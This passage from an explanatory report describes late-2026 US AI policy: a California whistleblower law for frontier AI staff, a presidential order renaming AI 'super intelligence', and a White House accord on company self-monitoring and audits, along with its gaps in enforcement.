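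The letter wasn't binding, but part of it became law. Since January 2026, California has protected certain employees of frontier AI developers who report a serious danger, and required the largest developers to provide an anonymous reporting channel. This gives staff a right that their employer can't cancel by rewriting its policy, though they still need to notice the danger and be willing to risk their careers.

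### The White House accord

The American government officially declared a new era on 29 September 2026 with President Trump's order "Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence". The order told federal agencies to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" wherever the law allowed. Unlike Einstein in 1947, it named no condition that had changed. It asked officials to propose a legal definition of the new term within 60 days, so the government announced the era before defining it. In a poll that Crowell & Moring cite, 53 percent of people preferred the old name and 9 percent the new one.

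The same day, Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarised its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Each company is to monitor its models for dangerous abilities and unauthorised access, and have an internal team check that the monitoring works. It will also hire an outside auditor and set up an independent board committee to oversee both.

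The heads of Microsoft, AMD and several other companies attended but did not sign the accord, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*. The accord has no common auditor or testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. A company could pick a lenient auditor, and two companies could pass after quite different examinations. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it has no formal means of enforcement, according to Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026).

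The accord still adds to a company's own promises. Six competitors made the same commitments in public, and regulators may investigate a company that breaks them for unfair or deceptive practices. The accord also provides for outside audits during training, when several of the 2026 incidents happened. But if an auditor finds a model too dangerous to continue training, the accord requires the company to fix the problem but not to pause training.

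In December 2026 it was too early to say whether the accord would last. Officials met the companies on 3 December and agreed on the first deadlines, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). Each company was to form its internal team and hire an auditor by 31 December, and to have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027. The companies would also "aim" for their board committees to review their compliance by 31 January.
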